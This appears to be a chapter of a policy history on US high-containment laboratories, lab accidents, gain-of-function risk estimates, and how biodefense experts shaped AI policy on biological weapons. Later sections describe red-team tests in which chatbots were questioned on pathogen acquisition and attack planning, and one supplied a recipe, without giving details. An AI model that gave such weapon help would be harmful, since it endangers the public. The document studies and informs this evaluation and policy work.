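The skills and equipment that Aum Shinrikyo lacked are common in laboratories that study dangerous pathogens. In response to the anthrax letters, the United States built many more of these laboratories and cleared thousands more people to work in them, to develop vaccines and drugs against future attacks. This created what Sunstein calls a substitute risk, because each new laboratory is another place where a pathogen can escape or an employee can steal one.

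### Biosafety levels and select agents

A *high-containment laboratory* is one that operates at either of the top two of the four biosafety levels in American guidelines, BSL-3 and BSL-4. BSL-3 is for pathogens that can infect people through the air and may be fatal, such as the bacterium that causes tularemia. Workers handle open cultures in ventilated cabinets, air flows into the room and not out of it, and staff enter through two self-closing doors. BSL-4 is for exotic and often untreatable infections such as Ebola. It requires a separate building or an isolated zone with its own air supply. Staff use sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits supplied with air, and they shower before leaving. The level depends on the task as well as the organism, so a hospital can test a patient's sample for anthrax at BSL-2, while experiments that spray anthrax into the air need BSL-3.

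*Select agents* are pathogens and toxins that the government regulates because someone could use them to cause severe harm. Congress ordered the first list in 1996, a year after a white supremacist in Ohio bought plague bacteria by mail. The early rules covered only transfers between laboratories, so a scientist who already had anthrax needed no permission to keep it. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the rules to possession and use. Laboratories must now register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture, write security and safety plans, and report any theft, loss or release. The FBI checks everyone who needs access. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories*, about 200 institutions destroyed their stocks or gave them away instead of registering.

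These rules apply to listed organisms, so a BSL-3 laboratory that studies only West Nile virus, which is not on the list, does not have to register.

### How many laboratories

The best figures come from the Government Accountability Office's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), which counted the institutions registered with the CDC, their BSL-3 laboratories, the people cleared for access and the CDC's inspectors.

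| Year | Institutions | BSL-3 laboratories | People cleared | Inspectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | 150 | 415 | 8,335 | 25 |
| 2005 | 210 | 782 | 9,603 | 29 |
| 2006 | 237 | 1,086 | 10,134 | 31 |
| 2007 | 238 | 1,176 | 10,473 | 27 |
| 2008 | 242 | 1,362 | 10,365 | 28 |

The number of laboratories more than tripled, but the number of cleared people rose by only 24%. Some of the growth in laboratories may reflect how they were counted, because full registration began only in late 2003 and institutions could report a suite of rooms as one laboratory or as several. But institutions were also building new laboratories. For most of the previous 50 years, only two institutions had BSL-4 laboratories. Seven such laboratories were operating by June 2009, and GAO expected 13 once those under way were finished. The Congressional Research Service cited an estimate that existing and planned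 BSL-4 floor space had grown twelvefold since 2004.

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) put the number of registered laboratories at 1,495 in 2010. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) gives a figure of 276, which is not comparable because it counts registered institutions, some of which contain many laboratories. There were 386 registered institutions in early 2009, including those registered with the Department of Agriculture, so the number had fallen by more than a quarter.

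Nobody knew how many high-containment laboratories the United States had. GAO asked 12 federal agencies whether they were responsible for tracking all of them and whether they knew the total, and all 12 answered no to both questions. Two official attempts to count them had found 277 and 630, both far fewer than GAO found in the register alone. In Britain, by contrast, a new laboratory needed a regulator's consent or licence before it could start work on such pathogens.

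No one had worked out how many laboratories the country needed. Each agency had built for its own purposes with whatever money Congress provided. GAO asked the White House to put someone in charge of assessing the national need, and the National Security Staff replied that this would not be a good use of resources. In 2014 GAO told Congress that, more than 12 years into the expansion, it still could not find a government-wide projection of that need. GAO had made much the same complaint about counterterrorism spending in 1997.

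### The insider

In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefense institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, as the sole sender of the anthrax letters. He had died of a drug overdose a week earlier, so no court tested the case. Investigators had pursued Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at the institute, and the government had agreed that June to pay him about $5.8 million.

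The FBI's scientific evidence centred on a flask of anthrax spores, labelled RMR-1029, in Ivins's care. Spores from the letters shared several rare mutations with those in the flask. At the FBI's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed this work and reported in 2011. It found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask as the source, but not proof of it, because the FBI had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently in another culture. The committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It did not judge the rest of the FBI's case, which included Ivins's unexplained late hours in the laboratory and investigators' belief that he had given them false samples.

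If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins, an Army biodefence researcher, mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, the deadliest biological attack on the United States in modern times came from its own biodefence programme. Later screening did not work well in his case. He kept his security clearance for years after the attack and passed a polygraph test about it. According to GAO, the Army barred him from its high-containment laboratories in November 2007 while certifying him under its new staff reliability programme. Counting stocks also offers little protection, because a thief could take a tiny sample and grow more.

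GAO pointed out that Ivins would be one culprit in some 60 years among several thousand people with similar opportunities, and called the historical probability of a repeat very small. But that probability depends on how many people have access. If 3,000 had access at any one time, the rate would be one attack per 180,000 person-years. At that rate, the roughly 15,300 people the select-agent programme had cleared by early 2009 would produce another attacker about every 12 years. One case is far too few to establish a rate, and many cleared people are guards or maintenance workers who could not make a weapon. Still, the calculation shows how expanding biodefence can make a remote danger likely enough to plan for. The same problem may arise where companies test AI systems for dangerous biological knowledge.

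The programme still screens people and refused access to 18 of them in 2024 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). A federal advisory board had found little evidence that more intrusive checks on personality and behaviour could identify a future attacker.

### Accidents

Most laboratory accidents harm nobody, and some are discovered only by chance. In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock, while cleaning a chamber used to spray the bacteria. She had no clearance to work with them. Federal inspectors visited 13 days later and noticed nothing, because she did not yet know she was infected. Doctors first thought she had influenza, and she became seriously ill before a laboratory identified the cause about two months after her exposure. The university did not report the infection for a year, until a watchdog group found it in documents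 obtained for another purpose. The Scientist reported that the university paid a $1 million fine.

In June 2014, staff in a CDC bioterrorism laboratory prepared anthrax samples with a method that did not reliably kill the spores, checked too soon for survivors, and sent the samples to colleagues in less protected laboratories. The CDC offered antibiotics and vaccine to about 80 employees who might have been exposed, and nobody fell ill. Weeks later, CDC managers learned of a potentially worse mistake. The agency's influenza laboratory had contaminated a mild bird flu sample with H5N1, a strain that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, and shipped it to an Agriculture Department laboratory. Scientists there discovered the error after their chickens died, but no person was infected. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports that the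 CDC then halted shipments from its high-containment laboratories. In July, workers at NIH also found decades-old vials of smallpox in a storage room, and tests showed that some still contained live virus.

The largest lapse involved Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that supplied killed anthrax for testing detectors. In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that Dugway had been shipping live spores by mistake for 12 years, to nearly 200 laboratories worldwide. Dugway had irradiated the spores, but its tests missed some that survived. Doctors gave preventive antibiotics to 31 people, most of them at an American air base in South Korea, and none became ill.

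GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* found that the programme could not determine how often laboratories failed to fully inactivate a pathogen. The programme counted ten such cases between 2003 and 2015, and GAO identified another 11.

Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so even a bad accident with it would have hurt mainly the people in the room. An accident with a contagious pathogen could be far worse. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a pipe at a research site in Pirbright, southern England, and infected cattle on nearby farms. In 2004 workers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a coronavirus. One of them infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected others. The outbreak reached nine cases before quarantine ended it.

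### How likely is a pandemic from a laboratory?

The most important estimates concern *gain-of-function research* in the narrow sense of experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. In 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin separately reported altering H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do.

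In December 2014, the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger of such work in the journal *mBio*. Inglesby directed the Center for Health Security, whose founders had written Dark Winter, so the warning came from within the biodefense community.

1. Select-agent laboratories at BSL-3 had reported four infections among staff over fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year.
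2. Models of an influenza-like virus suggested that one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting an outbreak that nobody could contain.
3. Multiplying these gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work.

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that a pandemic started by a laboratory accident could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. If the chance of such a pandemic is between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory-year, the expected toll is between 200 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Few other experiments have an expected toll of even 200. They also argued that safer research could answer most of the same questions, so the expected deaths should be weighed only against the additional benefit of the dangerous experiments.

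The 0.2% appears to be a rate per registered institution rather than per laboratory. The figure of 2,044 averages 292 a year from 2004 to 2010, which is close to the number of registered institutions. GAO counted several times as many individual laboratories, so the rate per laboratory was probably well below 0.1%. That would cut the estimate for a single laboratory by a factor of three or more, though many accidents go unreported, which would raise it.

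Each additional laboratory adds to the total risk of an escape. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2012, Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester assumed a 0.3% yearly chance of an escape from each of 42 institutions that worked with live pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. The chance of at least one escape over 13 years is 1 − 0.997^(42 × 13), or about 80%. Only some escapes would cause a pandemic. If 5% of them spread out of control, the 13-year risk of a pandemic is about 8%, and if 60% do, it is more than 60%. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the years since 2012, unless a laboratory escape caused COVID-19.

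Fouchier replied in *mBio* in 2015 that a rate drawn from ordinary BSL-3 laboratories and many different pathogens was a poor guide to the risk in his own. His staff worked with the virus in sealed cabinets inside an enhanced BSL-3 facility. They were vaccinated against H5N1, had antiviral drugs available, and would go into quarantine after an accident. After accounting for each safeguard, he calculated that a laboratory infection would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. For his laboratory, that rate is at least three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

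Fouchier was right that precautions should lower the accident rate, and nobody has shown that his altered virus would spread among people as it did among ferrets. But his estimate, like Mueller's twenty steps, treats failures as independent, when a single mistake can defeat several safeguards at once. The CDC's shipment of H5N1 was such a mistake, because people who think they have a mild virus have no reason to take their strongest precautions. His estimate of one accident in more than twice the age of the universe is so low because it leaves out the kind of mistake that would cause an accident.

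The 1977 H1N1 influenza pandemic may have come from research. The virus was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s, which suggests that it had been stored in a freezer. Many virologists suspect that a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident released it.

The origin of COVID-19 is unresolved. American intelligence agencies disagree about it, most with low confidence. In 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group judged that the available evidence favoured a natural spillover from animals, but it could not exclude a laboratory leak because China had not shared the necessary data. If a leak was the cause, one accident killed far more people than all recorded terrorist attacks combined, and estimates like Lipsitch and Inglesby's would look much more plausible.

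### Oversight of risky pathogen research

The accidents of 2014 changed policy faster than the ferret experiments had. That October the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments expected to make influenza viruses or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous as airborne infections in mammals. The pause lasted until December 2017, when HHS adopted a framework under which a panel would review such projects before they were funded. The panel reviewed only proposals referred to it by funding agencies such as NIH, and had reviewed three by 2021.

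A broader policy followed in 2024, covering more pathogens and making scientists and their institutions responsible for identifying risky work at the start. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* notes that it was due to take effect in May 2025. On 5 May, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China, paused it at home, and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The office missed that deadline in September 2025, which left researchers unsure which experiments the pause covered.

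Bills introduced in Congress in early 2025 would make tougher rules permanent. GAO describes one that would ban federal grants to institutions that do certain gain-of-function work, and two others that would create an independent board with power over funding. According to CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*, GAO itself made the more modest request that HHS publish more about how it evaluates and reduces the risks of the projects it reviews.

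An independent board would address a weakness that GAO found in the select-agent programme in 2017. The CDC and the Agriculture Department run the programme and also own laboratories that it inspects. Britain gives the job to a separate safety agency. Many scientists resist additional rules, and the virologist Peter Palese complained in 2009 that "we are oversighted enough." His complaint has some merit for a university that already answers to several agencies, but none for a company that works with unlisted pathogens using its own money. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research.

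### What the laboratories produced, and whether risk grows with their number

Because researchers cannot ask volunteers to inhale anthrax, drug regulators have since 2002 accepted animal experiments as evidence that treatments for such diseases work, and those experiments need high containment. Army scientists at Fort Detrick showed that the antiviral remdesivir protected monkeys from Ebola several years before doctors gave it to COVID-19 patients. In 2020 an NIH laboratory in Montana, whose BSL-4 section had opened during the expansion, tested the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine in monkeys. Growing the live virus required BSL-3, and the country had those rooms and trained staff when the pandemic began. State health departments also gained from the expansion. In a 1998 survey, 12 of 38 states reported having a public health laboratory at BSL-3, and by 2009 all 50 states had one.

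Some of the construction was poor value. In 2008 Boston University finished a laboratory paid for largely by the federal government, but lawsuits and safety reviews delayed its BSL-4 work for about nine years. By 2012 the National Academy of Sciences still saw a critical need for a BSL-4 laboratory that could hold large animals such as cattle. A national assessment might have caught both problems.

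In 2013 the White House science office told GAO it did not accept that the expansion had increased the overall risk. GAO replied that each laboratory has some chance of an accident, so each additional one adds to the national risk, even if all of them are very safe. This is correct if the old laboratories keep operating as before, but the total can fall if safer ones replace them. For example, 100 old laboratories that each have a 0.4% yearly chance of infecting a worker would cause an expected 0.4 infections a year. If 300 modern laboratories with a 0.1% chance each took over their work, the expected number would be 0.3.

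Risk can also grow faster than the number of laboratories if experience is spread thinner. GAO found no national standards for training the new workers, and the CDC had only three more inspectors in 2008 than in 2004. However, the cleared workforce grew far more slowly than the number of laboratories, which limits the risk because people make the mistakes and commit the thefts. The program's published record since then is limited but reassuring. APHIS, the Agriculture Department's inspection service, reported that none of the few incidents in 2024 posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture.

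The risk of a pandemic depends much less on the total number of laboratories than the risk from insiders does. Most of the 1,495 laboratories registered in 2010 had no pathogen that could start a pandemic, and Klotz and Sylvester found only 42 institutions in the world that had one. Closing a hundred anthrax laboratories would reduce the number of potential insiders but barely change the pandemic risk. Strict rules for a few dozen institutions, including any that are privately funded, could remove much of that risk.

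## How biodefense institutions and experts carried the concern into AI policy

Many of the people who now assess AI for biological dangers come from the field that grew up around the anthrax letters. By the time chatbots appeared, that field had already turned to a much larger fear than anthrax. Inglesby, who warned in 2014 that altered influenza viruses could escape from laboratories, testified to a Senate subcommittee in 2023 on the benefits and risks of AI in health care (*Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, Inglesby, 2023). Jassi Pannu, a senior scholar at his center, testified to a House subcommittee in December 2025 (*Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu, 2025).

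### From bioterrorism to global catastrophe

The names of Inglesby's center reflect the change. It opened in 1998 as a center for civilian biodefense and became the Center for Biosecurity in 2003, when its staff moved to the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. It adopted "health security" in its name in 2013 and returned to Johns Hopkins in 2017. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Our History*, the center's original subject was the vulnerability of American civilians to biological weapons. Its present aim is a future in which severe pandemics can no longer threaten the world.

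In 2017 researchers at the center proposed defining "global catastrophic biological risks" as sudden, extraordinary disasters that governments and companies could not control even by working together. The cause could be natural, accidental or deliberate, including terrorism.

Several developments pushed the field in this direction. There was no second anthrax attack, and funding for defense against bioterrorism became harder to justify. The ferret experiments of 2011 suggested that scientists could make a virus more dangerous than any in nature, and cheap gene editing became available soon afterwards. Donors who cared most about threats to humanity as a whole also began to fund the work.

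The death tolls in the exercises rose as the fear grew. Dark Winter ended with a projection of one million American deaths. In Clade X, which the center ran in 2018, an engineered virus killed 150 million people worldwide. In 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) ran an exercise with the Munich Security Conference in which terrorists released an engineered mpox virus that killed about 270 million. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, funded both later exercises.

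With death tolls that large, a pandemic can rank first in expected harm even if its probability is so low that decades without a disaster would not test the estimate. Forecasts like Graham and Talent's could be checked because they gave a date.

### The organisations and their funders

| Organisation | Founded | Work on AI and biology | Who has paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 1998 | Testimony to Congress, policy on DNA screening | Federal agencies, foundations, Open Philanthropy |
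| NTI | 2001 | Sharing warnings about AI, policy on DNA screening | Ted Turner at first, later Open Philanthropy and OpenAI |
| RAND | 1948 | Trials of AI help with planning an attack | Mostly federal agencies, also Open Philanthropy |
| Gryphon Scientific | 2005 | Testing chatbots for their developers from 2023 | Federal contracts, then AI developers |
| SecureBio | Early 2020s | Tests of what AI models know about virology | Philanthropy, including Open Philanthropy |

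Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money does the most good. Many of its members give great weight to dangers that could end civilisation. A copy of the funder's biosecurity page kept by Longterm Wiki lists more than 140 grants worth over $260 million in total. That is less than a twentieth of what the federal government spent on civilian biodefense in an ordinary year. But most of that government money went to research, drugs and public health staff, and few other donors pay people to study the worst possible pandemics.

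The Hopkins center had received over $40 million from Open Philanthropy by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*. The center also still lists older supporters, including the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which began funding civilian biodefense around 2000.

Jason Matheny connected biodefense to AI policy at RAND, where Brian Jenkins had doubted that terrorists wanted mass casualties. Matheny became RAND's president in 2022, after working at the Hopkins center during its Pittsburgh years, running a research agency for the intelligence services and serving in the White House. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave him $5.5 million to spend at his discretion, which he used for technology policy training and research. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging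 Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October, and the funder added $2.5 million in 2024. All three gifts came from its programme on AI risk. It separately gave $14 million for RAND's biosecurity work. The four gifts total $32.5 million, a modest share of RAND's income, but one funder was paying for research on both AI risk and biosecurity at the same institution.

Sam Nunn, who played the President in Dark Winter, founded NTI with the media owner Ted Turner in 2001. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons*, OpenAI has given NTI a grant for an international system to share warnings about biological threats from AI. NTI takes money from a company whose products it warns about, which could lead it to overstate or understate the danger. Funding to study a danger gives NTI a reason to find one, but OpenAI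 presumably would not want its own product singled out.

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-founded SecureBio. He was too young to take part in the debates of the 1990s, and his concern began with what new biological techniques could do. Sentinel Bio, a newer grantmaker, focuses on controlling the supply of synthetic DNA.

### The box of test tubes

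Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist, inspected Iraqi sites for the United Nations before founding the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. After the government paused gain-of-function funding in 2014, the National Institutes of Health hired Gryphon to assess the risks and benefits of the research. In his *Written Statement* to a Senate forum on AI, Casagrande (2023) wrote that Anthropic had approached Gryphon to look for dangerous knowledge in its models, and that the firm's work with AI developers began in February 2023.

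Casagrande's staff wrote several dozen questions covering the path from choosing an agent to carrying out an attack, and asked each at least ten times because a chatbot's answers vary. The models made mistakes and invented facts, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. With the developers' help, the team also tested versions that stood in for models several months or a year older. These did significantly worse on more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times. Casagrande concluded that the same study would probably have found little risk a year earlier, and that a year later dangerous models might already be on sale.

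In April 2023 he took the concern to the government. Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* describes him carrying a small black box into a heavily guarded building next to the White House. The box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). Dance's *New York Times* article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* identifies Esvelt as the person who had questioned the chatbot and packed the tubes. Esvelt has also consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI.

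The box had much the same purpose as the bag of sugar that Defense Secretary Cohen held up in 1997, but it was better evidence because the chatbot's answers and the materials were real. However, Esvelt is an expert who could probably have compiled the list without help, so the demonstration did not show how much the chatbot would help a beginner. It also did not address the step at which Aum Shinrikyo failed, which was working successfully with living material in a laboratory.

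Casagrande was more careful in writing. He told the Senate forum that nobody had yet run a large enough experiment to show how much more AI helps an attacker than a search engine or a library does. A small joint trial with RAND had found that access to a chatbot significantly improved the operational part of teams' attack plans but not the scientific part. In November 2023, he told Semafor that the models were far more capable than he had expected.

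Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had brought the same work to Congress on 25 July 2023. Fox News quotes him telling senators that his company had spent six months studying the misuse of biology with "world-class biosecurity experts", and he called the danger medium-term.

### The concern reaches governments

Lentzos and colleagues describe a second route into AI policy. OpenAI published its own assessment of GPT-4's biological risks in spring 2023. A few weeks later *Science* reported on an MIT exercise in which undergraduates used chatbots to find out how someone might obtain a pandemic virus. Within an hour they had a list of four candidates and advice on getting them. More reports followed, and by autumn the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was warning that AI could make biological weapons easier to build. The declaration governments issued at his AI safety summit in November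 named biotechnology as an area of particular concern.

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. He ordered a study of how AI might help people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Developers also had to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Biology was the only subject with its own limit, which was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

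It is hard to say how much the box contributed to this. Bloomberg reported that the briefing alarmed officials, but the *Science* story and OpenAI's report were public by then, and biosecurity specialists had been asking for DNA screening since the 2000s.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but his AI plan of July 2025 also called for DNA screening and for testing advanced models for biological risks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August 2026, however, that the White House team on biological dangers had shrunk rapidly, and that at times, according to three former officials, nobody there worked only on biosecurity.

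### Biological thresholds at the AI companies

A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a developer has committed to adopt stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first policy built on such thresholds in September 2023. It called its levels of protection AI Safety Levels, or ASL, and modelled them loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. OpenAI published its own policy in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three policies covered biological weapons from the start.

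| Developer and level | Help that triggers it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use such weapons | ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, as a precaution |
| OpenAI, High | Meaningful help for a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat | Applied to ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, as a precaution |
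| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | In use from 2026 |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significant help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes | Judged not reached by Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 |

Anthropic and OpenAI both made their 2025 decisions under uncertainty. Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but the company had not concluded that it had. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Porter Goss was just as unsure about missing Russian nuclear material in 2005, and his answer mainly frightened people. The developers, by contrast, had written down in advance what they would do. Anthropic added filters that block dangerous answers and tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers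 that encode what it has learned.

By 2026 the thresholds had begun to cover the larger disasters the field feared. CB-2 concerns an outcome worse than COVID-19, and no terrorist has come close to causing one. OpenAI also has a Critical level for models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat.

None of these levels includes a probability. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to supply one. They proposed comparing companies by expected harm, which they calculate for each type of attack as

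expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from a success

The extra harm due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. For cyberattacks, they could start from an estimate of about $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, but they found the evidence on biology too thin for any defensible number. The baseline for biology is five deaths since 2001, and nobody knows how many groups are trying to carry out attacks. Because nobody has been able to estimate the expected harm, biology's place at the top of the developers' lists depends on the size of the worst case.

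### What the laws cover

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models are powerful enough to pose systemic risks must always assess the danger of those models helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with the dangers of loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

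California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws define a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The California law lists expert-level help with biological weapons as one way this could happen.

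The legal threshold of fifty casualties is far below the hundreds of millions of deaths in the exercises. Aum's sarin attack in Tokyo, which killed 12 people and badly hurt 54, would have passed it. The anthrax letters, which killed or sickened 22, would not have, although the cleanup cost might have met the threshold for damage. Legislators have therefore set their limit close to what terrorists have done, while the companies' highest level describes something nobody has done.

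### Screening DNA orders

Screening DNA orders, the proposal with the widest support, predates chatbots. In 2009, companies that make DNA to order formed the voluntary International Gene Synthesis Consortium to check customers and look for dangerous sequences. On 4 June 2026, a group of scientists, executives and former officials asked Congress to make such checks compulsory. According to Quartz (2026), the organisers were two Washington policy groups, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress. NSCEB (2026), a congressional commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories in the first week.

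*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as signatories alongside veterans of biodefense. The signatories also include Richard Danzig, who led the study of Aum Shinrikyo; Kenneth Bernard, who was George W. Bush's special assistant for biodefense; Inglesby; Esvelt; and the head of NTI.

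The idea that an old alarm about bioterrorism had moved to AI fits other signatories much less well. Richard Ebright signed, though he had organised the microbiologists' protest against biodefense spending in 2005. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil* and a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI, also signed. The text was written so that he could sign it. Its signatories called the present evidence on AI and biological threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI.

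The AI companies also had little to lose by signing, because the rules would apply to another industry. Large DNA suppliers that already screen had their own reason to sign, since compulsory rules would stop competitors from saving money by skipping the checks. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), a policy brief by a scholar at the Johns Hopkins center, names industry support as one reason for the proposal's momentum and warns of regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to suit themselves.

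The White House acted first, issuing a national policy on DNA screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy. Anyone with federal life sciences funding who buys synthetic DNA, or the benchtop machines that make it, will have to use certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers can lose federal funding for up to five years for a violation, which can also count against their whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

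Private laboratories with no federal money are exempt. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the rules, but neither had become law by mid-November 2026. The NTI article calls for one combined bill early in 2027.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the coverage in *Science*, reports specialists' reactions to the policy. Esvelt welcomed it but found important parts vague. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the agency in charge, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would get the money to carry it out. Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins center pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States, omits machines already in use and does nothing about other ways of altering a pathogen. She would rather see more spent on vaccines and hospitals,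 which help whatever the source of an epidemic.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at Sentinel Bio set targets for 2030. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Anyone can check whether suppliers meet these targets, whereas no one could check the progress of the campaign against bioterrorism after 2001 in this way. Meeting them would still not show that an attack had become less likely.

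### How much the continuity explains

One explanation for the priority AI policy gives to bioweapons is that the biodefense field was looking for a new threat and found one in AI. There is substantial evidence for this. The same institutions, and some of the same people, were active in both 2001 and 2026. Developers and legislators adopted the field's CBRN label, and Anthropic did not name levels for chemical and biological weapons alone until 2026. Anthrax and AI also appear together in the title of a November 2026 report by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, *Seeking the Source: Biological Attribution from Anthrax to AI*, which is listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

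These groups have a financial reason to stress the worst case. Coefficient Giving says its biosecurity fund is for catastrophic risks, "especially ones from advanced technology". An applicant who thinks AI will mostly help amateurs poison a few people has less to offer such a fund than one who expects pandemics. Even if no applicant exaggerates, the funder can choose people who already believe in the largest dangers. Lentzos and colleagues complain that experts and officials still build exercises around worst cases, citing both Dark Winter and the 2021 mpox exercise.

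But the same field produced the leading sceptics. Gronvall works at the center that wrote Dark Winter. Ouagrham-Gormley teaches in a biodefense programme that George Mason University set up after the anthrax letters, and her account of tacit knowledge is the best reason to doubt that a chatbot could make a novice dangerous. The State Department sponsored the critique by Lentzos and her co-authors. The institutions that warn most have also published results that weaken their case. RAND's 2023 trial found no significant gain on the scientific side, and in November 2026 SecureBio and RAND analysed why chatbots had failed to help novices in a laboratory.

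The developers also had their own reasons. Anthropic approached Gryphon, and Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics. In 2024 OpenAI rated biological and chemical risk as low for GPT-4o and medium for its successor o1, and its rating reached High in 2025. The concern rose with the models' test results, which would not have happened if it had been merely inherited. A less flattering motive is publicity, since a company that warns its product could help start a pandemic is also advertising the product's capability. The safeguards do have a downside, though, because they turn away biologists with legitimate questions.

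AI developers can also see misuse of their models that outsiders cannot. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five cases since the previous December in which people used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Two of them involved gain-of-function research. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the cases were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". That caveat counts against the charge that Anthropic was exaggerating the threat. The article also cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will within two to three years. This is a less precise measure than Lugar's survey, which asked respondents for a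 probability.

The ranking probably owes most to ideas that the funders and the AI companies already shared. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, estimated a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics within a century, a risk second only to that from AI. Open Philanthropy had promised $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Several of Anthropic's founders had moved in the same circles for years. They would very likely have put engineered pandemics near the top of their list even without the anthrax letters, and COVID-19 made the choice easier to explain to others.

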